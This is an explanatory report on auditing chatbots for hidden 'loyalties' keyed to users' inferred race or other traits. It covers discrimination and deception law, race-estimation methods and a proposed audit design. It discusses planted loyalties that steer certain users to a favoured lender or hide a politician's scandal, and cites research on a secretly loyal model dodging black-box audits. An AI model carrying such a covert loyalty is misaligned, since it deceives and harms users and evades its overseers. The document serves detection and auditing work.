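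President Trump's executive order requires all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The administration must also reassess its pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that rely on the doctrine. The Attorney General must repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Attorney General is also to determine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

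The administration argues that the doctrine pushes organisations into race-conscious policies to even out results. Opponents, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in *Trump's Executive Order*, argue that the order misunderstands the law.

Agencies have since begun to change their rules. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its regulation on credit discrimination. The following month the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Only the government could enforce those regulations, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under them.

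An executive order can't repeal a statute, though. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision recognising such claims in housing has not been overruled. States can also enforce their own laws unless a court finds that federal law overrides them.

None of this changes the law on disparate treatment, so anyone who deliberately planted a racial loyalty would face the same legal risk as before. The retreat mostly benefits companies that use such a model without knowing it. If an outsider planted a loyalty in a bank's chatbot, the bank would have no discriminatory motive, but it could still be liable under the doctrine of disparate impact.

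### Applying the law to a hidden loyalty

The mortgage example fits existing law most easily. In 2012 the Justice Department accused Wells Fargo of steering Black and Hispanic borrowers into subprime mortgages when white borrowers with similar credit got better loans. The bank denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay at least $175 million. A lender that used a chatbot to steer borrowers this way would face much the same accusation.

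Other loyalties are harder to challenge:

| What the loyalty does | Would discrimination law cover it? | What else might apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers apparently Black users to an overpriced mortgage | Very likely, in America and Europe | Consumer law |
| Recommends a paying airline's dearer flights to apparently wealthy users | Usually not, because wealth isn't a protected trait | Consumer law |
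| Hides a senator's scandal from apparent conservatives | Usually not, because few laws protect political views from private companies | The GDPR, in Europe |
| Gives apparently Black users worse advice about a family quarrel | Probably in Britain; doubtful under American federal law | Consumer law, if the company's claims about its chatbot were misleading |

Some discrimination laws do cover politics. Washington, D.C., for example, bans discrimination based on political affiliation. British law protects some philosophical beliefs, but not support for a party alone.

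American federal discrimination law mostly regulates particular activities, such as hiring, lending and renting out homes, so casual advice about something like a family quarrel is hard to bring under it. British law also covers services offered to the public, whether free or paid. A free chatbot that gave people worse answers because of their race could break the law in Britain even if it affected nobody's job, home or loan.

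Deception law often fits a hidden loyalty better than discrimination law does, because it addresses the secrecy. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The Commission doesn't have to show that the victims belong to a protected group or that anyone intended to mislead them. Failing to disclose that an airline pays for a chatbot's recommendations could be deceptive whether the customer is rich or poor. So could a company's promise that its chatbot gives unbiased answers, if a hidden loyalty makes the promise false.

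The EU's AI Act also bans certain AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", so it can cover poverty, which discrimination law seldom does. A model that pushed payday loans on desperate users might fall under this ban. The system has to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so selling someone a slightly overpriced flight wouldn't be enough.

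Consumer law is much less useful against a political loyalty. If a model leaves a senator's scandal out of a history lesson, the senator isn't selling anything, and in the United States the First Amendment limits how far the government can police political speech.

Any of these claims would also need evidence that an individual user is unlikely to have. Elauf knew she hadn't got the job, and Nikolova could see where the meters were in other districts. A borrower who asks a chatbot about refinancing sees one plausible answer and can't tell what the chatbot would have told someone else.

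## How do auditors measure treatment by a trait nobody declared?

Auditors can ask people about the trait or estimate it from existing records, such as surnames and addresses. Lawmakers disagree about whether to allow such estimates. Estimates can show how a company treats groups on average, but the common shortcut of assigning each person to their most likely group can badly distort the result. Chatbot logs add another problem, because the auditor would estimate the trait from the same cues that the model processes.

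### Two answers in New York

An insurance company in Manhattan might use software to screen job applicants and to price life insurance. It is allowed to infer its customers' race when it tests the pricing model, but nobody is allowed to infer the applicants' race in an audit of the hiring tool.

The hiring rule is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for disparate impact. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, and then calculates an impact ratio:

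impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the tool selects 30% of white women, the most successful group, and 24% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.8.

The city's official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), rules out estimates: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." The auditor normally needs records from real use of the tool. If there are too few, they can use other employers' records or test data, and the city sets no requirements for the test data.

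This avoids errors from guessing, but if most applicants don't state their race, the audit covers only the people who did, and they may not be typical. The employer has to publish the number of people whose group is unknown, but doesn't have to estimate how the tool treated them. An auditor may leave any group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but the published summary must still give that group's selection rate. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

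New York's financial regulator set out the insurance rule in Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024. According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), insurers should test with data they already hold or can reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods, and the regulator doesn't expect them to collect more. An insurer that finds disproportionate harm needs a legitimate explanation, and even with one, it must look for a less discriminatory method at least once a year. The pricing model may not use race, so insurers can use estimates of race only for testing.

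The difference between the two rules makes some sense. Large American employers have to report the racial make-up of their workforce to the federal government, so many already ask applicants about race. The city's law uses the same categories. Insurers usually have no such records.

### Colorado's unfinished test

Colorado came close to making estimation compulsory. A 2021 statute, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), bans insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside data or algorithms. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, from 2023, set out how life insurers would have to check:

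1. Estimate each applicant's race from their first name, surname and location.
2. Compare approval rates between the estimated groups, with the option of adjusting for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy.
3. Stop if the difference isn't statistically significant or is smaller than five percentage points.
4. Otherwise, fit a model of approvals on all the insurer's variables, once with estimated race and once without, and see whether the weight on any outside variable changes.

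The last step searches for proxies much as Prince and Schwarcz define them. In the earlier home insurance example, the weight on postcode fell once the model included age. The draft treated any change in a weight, however small, as unfair discrimination that the insurer had to fix. But adding a variable to a model nearly always changes the other weights a little. In logistic regression, the method the draft prescribed for approvals, they can change even if the new variable is unrelated to the old ones. An insurer that reached the last step would almost certainly have failed it.

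Colorado has not adopted the test, so its insurers don't currently have to estimate anyone's race. The regulation in force covers governance and risk management, and since October 2025 it has applied to car and health insurers as well as life insurers, according to a notice from the Colorado Division of Insurance (2025). It requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in an annual report. The division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) waived that requirement for the 2024 and 2025 reports because the state had never specified the tests. The bulletin's June 2026 version extends the waiver until the state specifies them, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

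Colorado has also retreated from its general AI law, passed in 2024, which would have created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement in April 2026 (McDermott, *Colorado AI law in flux*, 2026). In May the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

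The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives people notice of automated decisions, a chance to correct their data and sometimes a human review, but it doesn't require anyone to test for bias. It exempts "differentiated product recommendations". It also exempts chatbots that nobody markets or configures for important decisions, if their terms of use forbid such decisions. A chatbot that only recommended one lender over another would probably be exempt, although Colorado's ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

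### How close is a close proxy?

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover automated hiring systems and add a definition of "proxy" (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026) gives the wording as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". An earlier draft said only "correlated". The final rules don't define "closely correlated" (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, 2025).

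Dialect shows why that matters. Suppose that a service has 10,000 users:

| | Write in African American English | Don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black users** | 520 | 780 | 1,300 |
| **Other users** | 174 | 8,526 | 8,700 |

Three quarters of the people who write in the dialect are Black, but only 40% of the Black users write in it. The correlation between race and dialect is about 0.50, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as a close correlation.

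Illinois avoided the problem by naming a proxy. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected groups. That rule is easier to enforce, but it doesn't cover dialect or surnames. Those would fall under a broader part of the amendment, which bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

California doesn't require testing, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, counts when somebody brings a claim. Waddell and colleagues list six relevant factors, including how recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results. None concerns how an employer should find out applicants' race. California does require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, so an auditor can at least examine it later.

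### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health insurers that didn't know their members' race. It uses census figures and this formula:

*P*(race | surname, area) ∝ *P*(race | surname) × *P*(area | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the racial group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in the area. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

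In a simplified example with only two groups, an invented applicant named Parker lives in a neighbourhood called Eastside. Nationally, 30% of Parkers are Black and 70% are white. Eastside is home to 0.10% of the country's Black people and 0.02% of its white people.

- Black: 0.30 × 0.0010 = 0.00030
- White: 0.70 × 0.0002 = 0.00014

The probability that this applicant is Black is 0.00030 ÷ (0.00030 + 0.00014), or about 68%. Based on the surname alone, the applicant was more likely to be white, but adding the address reversed that. The version in Colorado's draft also uses the first name, which adds another factor to the multiplication.

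The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. This is often false. Americans named Nguyen are much more likely than other Asian Americans to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood, so the formula underestimates the chance that a Nguyen who lives there is Asian.

Regulators have relied on such estimates in large cases. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so in 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used estimates to accuse the car lender Ally of charging minority borrowers more. Ally agreed to pay $98 million.

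### Why the likeliest group can mislead

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows why treating our applicant as Black, because 68% is more than half, can distort the measured disparity.

An invented lender approves half of its 1,000 applicants in Eastside, where 800 are Black and 200 are white. It approves 80% of its 1,000 applicants in Westside, where 200 are Black and 800 are white. The auditor knows these totals but not any individual's race. If the auditor assigns each applicant the more likely race, everyone in Eastside counts as Black and everyone in Westside as white, so the measured gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points.

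Now suppose the lender looks only at the neighbourhood. It approves 74% of white applicants and 56% of Black applicants, because 200 of the Black applicants live in Westside. The true gap is 18 points, which the shortcut exaggerates by two thirds.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues proposed using the probabilities as weights instead. Each Eastside applicant counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The approval rate for a group is then:

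rate = Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ÷ Σ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that applicant *i* belongs to the group, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the application and 0 if it didn't. In this example, weighting gives exactly the right answer.

It stops working when the lender treats Black and white neighbours differently. Suppose that Black applicants are 10 points less likely than white ones to get a loan in each neighbourhood, while the overall approval rates stay at 50% and 80%. The auditor's data look exactly the same as before, and so do both estimates:

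| How the lender decides | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood only | 18 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| By neighbourhood and race | 24.4 points | 30 points | 18 points |

The weighted estimate misses 6.4 points. If *p* is the Black share of applicants in each neighbourhood, *P* is their share overall and *d* is the gap between neighbours, the missing part here is:

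*p*(1 − *p*) × *d* ÷ [*P*(1 − *P*)] = 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 6.4

Weighting misses some of the discrimination that location can't explain, which is usually the kind an auditor most wants to find. The researchers tested both methods on real mortgage applications with known race, using location as the proxy. Assigning people to their most likely group generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning someone. The weighted estimates tended to be too low.

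Colorado's draft told insurers to enter estimated race as "dummy variables", which are normally either 0 or 1, but didn't explain how to turn a 68% probability into a 0 or a 1.

### What has improved since 2019

Kallus, Mao and Zhou later worked out how to calculate the full range of disparities that fit the data, instead of a single estimate. That range can be wide. In the lending example, it runs from a 70-point gap in favour of white applicants to a 10-point gap in favour of Black applicants. An auditor needs better proxies or extra assumptions to narrow it.

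Elzayn and colleagues did this for American tax audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, since the tax authority doesn't record race. They combined the weighted estimate with another that errs in the opposite direction under plausible conditions, and concluded that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They checked those conditions on taxpayers in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register.

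In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed*, McCartan and colleagues instead assume that a surname has no effect on the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are known. If so, any link between surnames and outcomes among people who match on location and those other facts reflects race. On North Carolina's voter records, their method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

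### From addresses to chat logs

An auditor with a chatbot's logs could put dialect in place of the surname and topic in place of the area:

*P*(race | dialect, topic) ∝ *P*(race | dialect) × *P*(topic | race)

The arithmetic carries over, and so does the advice to use weights, but much of what makes the method work for insurers is missing.

The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of every surname that at least 100 Americans share, but nobody publishes comparable data for dialects or chatbot topics. People also keep the same surname from one application to the next, but may write to a chatbot in dialect about dinner and in standard English about a cover letter. Dialect and topic therefore depend on each other within a racial group, which violates the formula's main assumption that they are independent.

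The most serious difference is that a lender can decide without looking at the surname, but a chatbot has to read the user's words. McCartan and colleagues' improvement assumes that the surname has no effect of its own. The same assumption about a user's dialect would be unsafe, because Tonneau and colleagues' results for OLMo suggest that dialect can change a model's answer without any inference about race.

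How much this matters depends on what a hidden loyalty responds to. Take the 10,000 users from the dialect table, and suppose the loyalty always recommends one lender when its condition holds and never otherwise. An auditor who estimates race from dialect alone, with perfectly accurate probabilities, would find these gaps between Black users and everyone else:

| What the loyalty responds to | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
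|---|---|---|---|
| The dialect | 38 points | 100 points | 38 points |
| The model's guess about race, if other cues make it right for everyone | 100 points | 67 points | 25 points |

The likeliest-group method exaggerates the first gap and understates the second. Weighting measures the first exactly but shrinks the second to a quarter of its size. An auditor who saw a weighted gap of 25 points could not tell that the loyalty affected every Black user and nobody else.

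### The true trait and the guessed one

An auditor needs to know both the trait each user has, which shows who is harmed, and the trait the model inferred, which shows what triggers the harm. Earlier we imagined a loyalty that acted whenever Llama guessed that a user was a woman. Sorting users by their real gender gave a gap of 42 points, but sorting them by Llama's guess would have given a gap of 100.

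Airbnb's Project Lighthouse deliberately measures a guessed trait. Because a host who discriminates reacts to the race a guest appears to be, an outside contractor judges guests' apparent race from their names and photos. In 2021, guests who seemed Black managed to book 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests who seemed white. People can judge reasonably well how other people will see a photo, but they are worse stand-ins for a language model, which might react to a detail that no human would notice.

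A language model used to label the users may share the audited model's stereotypes. If it does, its labels will resemble the audited model's guesses more than the users' real traits. For example, both models might classify a woman who asks about Linux as a man. Such labels could help an auditor find the activation condition, but they would misrepresent how the audited model treated women. The auditor should check the labels against people who have stated their gender, and say whether the results describe inferred or actual gender.

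### Must an audit profile the users?

To check whether a chatbot treats Muslims differently, an auditor who estimates traits has to build a list of users who are probably Muslim. That list could leak, a government could demand it, or the company could use it to sell advertising. It will also include some people who aren't Muslim. The auditor would be deliberately inferring users' religion, the same practice the audit is meant to detect in the chatbot. Estimates of religion or ethnicity would very likely count as sensitive data under Europe's GDPR.

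The EU's AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, who may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give anyone else access to it, which makes the exception nearly useless to an independent auditor. General chatbots aren't normally high-risk systems, so the exception usually doesn't cover them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and models.

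The simplest reply to the objection is to ask. Volunteers can state their own traits and put the auditor's questions to their own accounts, as CITP's participants did with questions about the election. Nobody has to guess who they are, and the accounts contain real cues. The drawback is scale. With 80 volunteers in each of two groups and one yes-or-no answer from each, an auditor can reliably detect only a gap of about 22 percentage points:

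(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.22

That is enough to detect a loyalty that nearly always acts on users with the targeted trait, but not a subtle one. People who volunteer for a privacy-invading study may also differ from those who refuse.

Donated histories, like the ones Zaman and Garimella collected, provide far more text per person, along with self-reported traits. An auditor could use them to measure how well dialect or topic predicts a trait, which would partly make up for the missing census. But each donor asked different questions, so a difference in the answers might reflect the questions rather than the trait. Conversations also contain details about friends, patients and colleagues who never agreed to the donation.

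Third, the company could run the analysis itself and release only totals. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, takes roughly this approach. A model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and the system drops groups that are too small before staff see the results. A company can also add random noise to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Under differential privacy, a strict version of this technique, the noise in a count might have a standard deviation of about 14. That much noise hardly matters in a count of 20,000 conversations about refinancing, but it would hide almost anything if a small religious group had only 20 such conversations.

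Giving the auditor only totals protects users' privacy, but the company still calculates those totals. If somebody inside the company planted the loyalty, the auditor would be relying on figures from the organization under suspicion.

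## How should an audit test for loyalties keyed to inferred traits?

An audit should test whether a cue about the user makes the model favour one company or politician over comparable rivals. Nobody has published a complete test of this kind on a commercial chatbot, but researchers have tried most of the parts for other purposes.

| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Compare the suspected principal with matched rivals | Yes, on a planted loyalty |
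| Signal each trait with several cues and add controls | Yes, in studies of ordinary bias |
| Measure whether a cue helps the principal more than a rival | Not for user traits |
| Work out how much influence the cue should have | Yes, for people described in a prompt, but not for users |
| Change the trait inside the model while the text stays fixed | Yes, for ordinary bias, but not for a loyalty |
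| Check real accounts, chat logs and training data | Each separately, but not together |

The examples below use the mortgage adviser again. Lender A is the suspected principal, and users who seem to be Black are the suspected target.

### Choosing principals, rivals and traits

The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials in hostile and allied states and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to a leading lab's training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. The essay covers loyalties that could help somebody seize power, so its list would not include a mortgage lender. An auditor testing commercial advice could start with companies that profit from the advice and have some way to influence the model, such as the developer's investors and business partners.

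An audit should compare how a model treats each principal with how it treats that principal's rivals, because a model can look loyal when it isn't. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor which politician was favoured and what condition triggered the loyalty. The auditor elicited loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest loyal model and in 70% with the unmodified version of that model. An auditor who looked only at behaviour toward that politician would have wrongly identified the unmodified model as the loyal one.

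The comparison was more useful when it included rival politicians, but only if the auditor knew the trigger. When the researchers put four other politicians into a fixed set of prompts, the medium-sized loyal model showed the behaviour 18% of the time for its real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. In a similar test, the automated auditor was given the principal but not the trigger, and the real principal didn't stand out.

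An audit should compare the principal with more than one rival. In one version of the model, the loyalty spread to other politicians in about a fifth of test conversations, and most of these politicians were politically close to the principal. An auditor who had picked one of these allies as the only rival would have underestimated the loyalty. For Lender A, the rivals should offer similar loans and be about as well known, and some should have no business ties to it.

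An audit should test traits that the principal has a reason to target and that the model has some chance of inferring. These include wealth and politics, even though discrimination law rarely covers them. Testing a trait that nobody would target, such as being left-handed, also helps show how often the audit raises a false alarm.

### Signalling the trait

The audit should signal each trait in several ways, because Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues to the same race can move a model's answers in different directions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue in seven models. The cues mostly gave similar results, but the choice of cue could still change a study's findings about bias.

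Each cue needs a control that changes the text in a similar way without suggesting the same trait:

| Cue | Version that suggests the user is Black | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "I am a Black woman." | "I am a left-handed woman." |
| Name | The user's name is Tyrone. | The user's name is Todd. |
| Dialect | The question in African American English | The same question in Appalachian English |
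| Past conversation | A Black volunteer's conversation about job hunting | A white volunteer's conversation about job hunting that is equally easy to read |
| Stored context | A saved note that the user belongs to Howard University's alumni network | The same note with Georgetown University |

The past conversations are matched on topic and reading level because either can change a model's advice by itself. Matching makes the cause of any difference clearer, but it also hides some of the harm real users would experience. If Black users talk about job hunting more often, a loyalty triggered by job hunting would affect more of them, and the matched test wouldn't show it. The auditor should therefore also run a version with conversations picked at random from each group.

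An audit should include some edits that should have no effect. *ACE-Align* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, used two such placebos: a different label for the respondent and a name with a different initial. If changing "Respondent A" to "Respondent B" shifts the model's choice of lender by four points, a four-point shift after a dialect cue is little evidence of a loyalty.

The auditor should also check whether the model recognised the cue. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested recognition separately from influence on the answer, using 13 models and cues such as the reliability of a source. Models that recognised the same evidence relied on it to very different degrees. For user traits, the auditor could ask the model in a separate conversation to infer the user's race from the cue. If the model recognises the cue and still treats the lenders alike, that is some evidence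 against a loyalty keyed to race. If it doesn't recognise the cue, the audit may never have met the condition for the loyalty.

### Separating loyalty from personalisation

Suppose that the model recommends Lender A more often when the question is in African American English. The dialect might have made the model favour A, or it might have made every large lender look like a safer choice. To tell these apart, the auditor can calculate how much the cue helps A and subtract how much it helps a rival, B:

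*D* = [*F*(A, cue) − *F*(A, no cue)] − [*F*(B, cue) − *F*(B, no cue)]

Here *F* is the share of trials in which the model recommends that lender. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. The difference inside each bracket is already standard in research on language models. For example, *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) compared answers to a user with one stated attribute with answers to a user with none. We subtract the rival's difference to test for loyalty to a principal.

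In an invented example, the model chooses between Lender A and a third lender, C, in half of the trials, and between B and C in the other half. All three offer identical terms, and the auditor varies the order in which they appear. Each percentage comes from 1,000 trials:

| | No cue | With cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Lender B | 50% | 51% | 1 point |

The difference is 12 − 1 = 11 percentage points. If the trials are independent, its standard error is:

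√[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 3.1 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 5 to 17 points, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in a single test.

A and B shouldn't compete directly. If they did, every extra recommendation for A would be one fewer for B, so a 12-point rise for A would show up as a 24-point difference.

The calculation removes any preference the model has for A regardless of who is asking, for example because A is famous. It also removes any effect of the dialect that helps A and B equally. It doesn't remove an association between A and Black customers that the model learned from ordinary text. If A has sponsored gospel festivals for years, a model may associate A with Black customers without anyone having intended it.

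More rivals help with this problem. With 20 rivals, the auditor can calculate the same difference for each of the 21 lenders, treating that lender as the suspect and the others as its rivals. If nothing sets A apart, it has a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of showing the largest difference.

Auditors can also compare the model with those from other companies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that one principal is unlikely to get into every leading lab, whereas models trained on much the same public text should share many ordinary associations. A planted loyalty is therefore more plausible if only one company's model favours A. But that difference could also come from how the companies train their models, and a preference shared by several models might still be planted, because an attacker who put text on the public web could reach them all.

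In the small software project *LoyalLens*, 2vane tried a related calculation, comparing a model trained to favour an invented principal with a control model that had almost identical training. An auditor of a commercial chatbot wouldn't have such a control.

### Thousands of tests

The first section imagined 30 principals, 20 groups of users and ten topics, which made 6,000 combinations. Five cues for each group raise that to 30,000. Each combination needs trials with the cue for the principal and for one rival, while the trials without a cue can serve all the groups. The total number of cells is:

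30,000 × 2 + 30 × 10 × 2 = 60,600

At 1,000 trials per cell, the audit needs 60.6 million trials, about four times the 14.8 million prompts that Tonneau and colleagues sent. At a tenth of a cent per trial, the audit would cost about $60,000, which a developer or regulator could afford but few volunteer groups could.

Loyalties that depend on two traits make the search larger. If the 20 groups come from ten traits with two values each, there are 180 ways to combine two traits, such as "Black and over 60". Lamerton and Roger estimate that a brute-force search would be too expensive for automated auditors that hold long conversations. They recommend ranking the principals by how likely they are to attack, and not testing conditions that are close in meaning. An auditor could also use a single list of names for each race, since different lists give nearly the same results, and use the savings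 to test dialect and past conversations.

Running so many tests also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 30,000 comparisons would produce about 1,500 significant differences in a model with no loyalty. About 14 of them would be as large as the 11 points in the example.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30,000 tests, a difference would have to exceed about 15 points to count, so a real 11-point difference would pass only about 10% of the time. It works much better to screen first and then retest the most suspicious results with new questions:

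| Method | Difference needed | Chance of catching a real 11-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 30,000 once, with 1,000 trials per cell | 15 points | About 10% |
| Keep the largest 300, then retest them with 4,000 trials per cell | About 8 points, then 6 | About 82% |

The second round needs at most 4.8 million more trials. These have to be new, because results the auditor picked for being large are partly large by luck.

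Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, dealt with the same problem while searching 1,024 small components of a model for the one that best matched real survey data. Robbani repeatedly shuffled the labels, so that any match was accidental, and recorded the best match each time. A real match counted only if its correlation beat a threshold that the best accidental match exceeded only about one time in 20. That threshold was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. An auditor could set a threshold the same way, by repeatedly shuffling which trials had the cue and recording the largest difference in the whole audit each time. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for the overlap among many of the tests.

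Repeating a few questions many times can also make a result look more certain than it is. If the auditor asks 20 questions 50 times each, and the real difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, that variation adds a standard error of 20 ÷ √20, or about 4.5 points. The total standard error rises from 3.1 to about 5.5 points, which makes the 11-point difference only borderline significant. With 1,000 different questions, the total standard error would be about 3.2 points.

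### How much influence should a cue have?

Lender A might be the better choice for some users, so an auditor who treats any influence of a cue as suspicious would also flag good advice.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, compared the influence of such cues with the amount that the evidence justified. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra in four steps:

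1. They invented pairs of patients described by numbers, such as test results. Some of the numbers tended to be higher in one of two groups, but the model never saw which group a patient belonged to.
2. They decided how much these group-linked numbers added to a patient's true risk, which could be nothing.
3. They showed the model 80 other patients with their risk scores, then asked which patient in a new pair should have priority.
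4. They replaced one patient's group-linked numbers with the values that patient would have had in the other group, and asked again.

The model's *reliance* on the numbers is the resulting change in the probability that it picks that patient. Wu and Xiao compared it with the reliance of a standard statistical method, Bayesian linear regression, that had learned from the same 80 patients:

excess = model's reliance − reference reliance

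The model relied on the numbers too much if the whole confidence interval is above zero, and too little if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

When the group-linked numbers had no connection with risk, the reference reliance averaged zero, but the models' reliance was between 21 and 29 percentage points. When the numbers were informative, the reference rose to 23 points, but the models' reliance hardly changed. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when it should have been zero and 21 points when it should have been 23. An audit that measured only the size of the effect would have found almost no difference between these two results.

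Four ordinary models with no known loyalty gave far too much weight to useless information that differed between groups. Excess reliance on such information is therefore weak evidence of a hidden loyalty by itself, and an audit still needs the comparison with rivals.

How the information was displayed also mattered. Qwen's reliance was 27 points when the useless information appeared as "level 1" to "level 4", and 10 points when the same categories appeared as meaningless two-letter codes. The other three models also showed less reliance with the codes, though DeepSeek's difference could be chance. Wu and Xiao recommend starting with ordered information that tracks group membership, such as income bands and credit tiers, and checking whether reliance falls when arbitrary codes replace the ordered labels. An audit should also match the real product closely, because in one of their tests, using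 different field names understated the effect by about eight points.

The experiment used simulated patients in a prompt, so applying it to a chatbot's users is a proposal. For mortgages, the auditor could collect real quotes from lenders A and B. Suppose A is cheaper for 54% of Black borrowers and 50% of everyone else. A well-informed adviser would then recommend A four percentage points more often to Black users. The difference in the example was 11 points, so seven are excess. If the quotes are accurate, the confidence interval for the excess runs from about 1 to 13 points, which is some evidence of excess, but much weaker evidence than the original 11 points suggested.

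That reference assumes that an adviser may use race at all. Wu and Xiao measure only what the evidence predicts and leave it to others to judge whether a particular use is lawful or fair. In mortgage lending, the law may require an adviser to ignore the four points too.

### Changing the trait inside the model

A white-box auditor can change the trait that the model infers without changing a word of the conversation. Chen and colleagues did this for wealth, and Karvonen and Marks neutralised race and gender in hiring decisions. Nobody has published the same test for a planted loyalty to a principal. It would work like this:

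1. Find the direction in the model's activations that represents the trait, using texts unrelated to mortgages.
2. Check that this direction also distinguishes the cues in the audit, including dialect.
3. Give the model a mortgage question with no cue, and push its activations along the direction, first one way and then the other.
4. Compare the effect on Lender A with the effect on Lender B.

If *v* is the direction, the estimate is:

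*D*ᵥ = [*F*(A, +*v*) − *F*(A, −*v*)] − [*F*(B, +*v*) − *F*(B, −*v*)]

The auditor should repeat this with random directions at the same strength, because a strong enough push in any direction can disturb a model's answers.

Together with the test that changes the text, this can help show what the loyalty responds to:

| A cue in the text favours A | Pushing the activations favours A | Likely explanation |
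|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The behaviour depends on the inferred trait. |
| Yes | No | The behaviour depends on the cue itself, or the auditor found the wrong direction. |
| No | Yes | The cues were too weak for the model to infer the trait. |
| No | No | There is no sign of a loyalty to A in these tests. |

The third row gives the best reason for white-box access. GPT-5.2 identified writers who used dialect as Black only about 10% of the time, so an audit that relied on dialect could miss a loyalty that intervening directly on the model's internals would reveal.

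The test depends on finding a good representation of the trait, which Robbani shows can be difficult. The study measured the distances between 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29, inside Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and compared them with the differences between the groups' answers to real surveys. The correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by education and income. For groups defined by race and religion, it was only 0.2 to 0.3 and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In such a model, an auditor would probably find it harder to cleanly change the representation of race than that of income.

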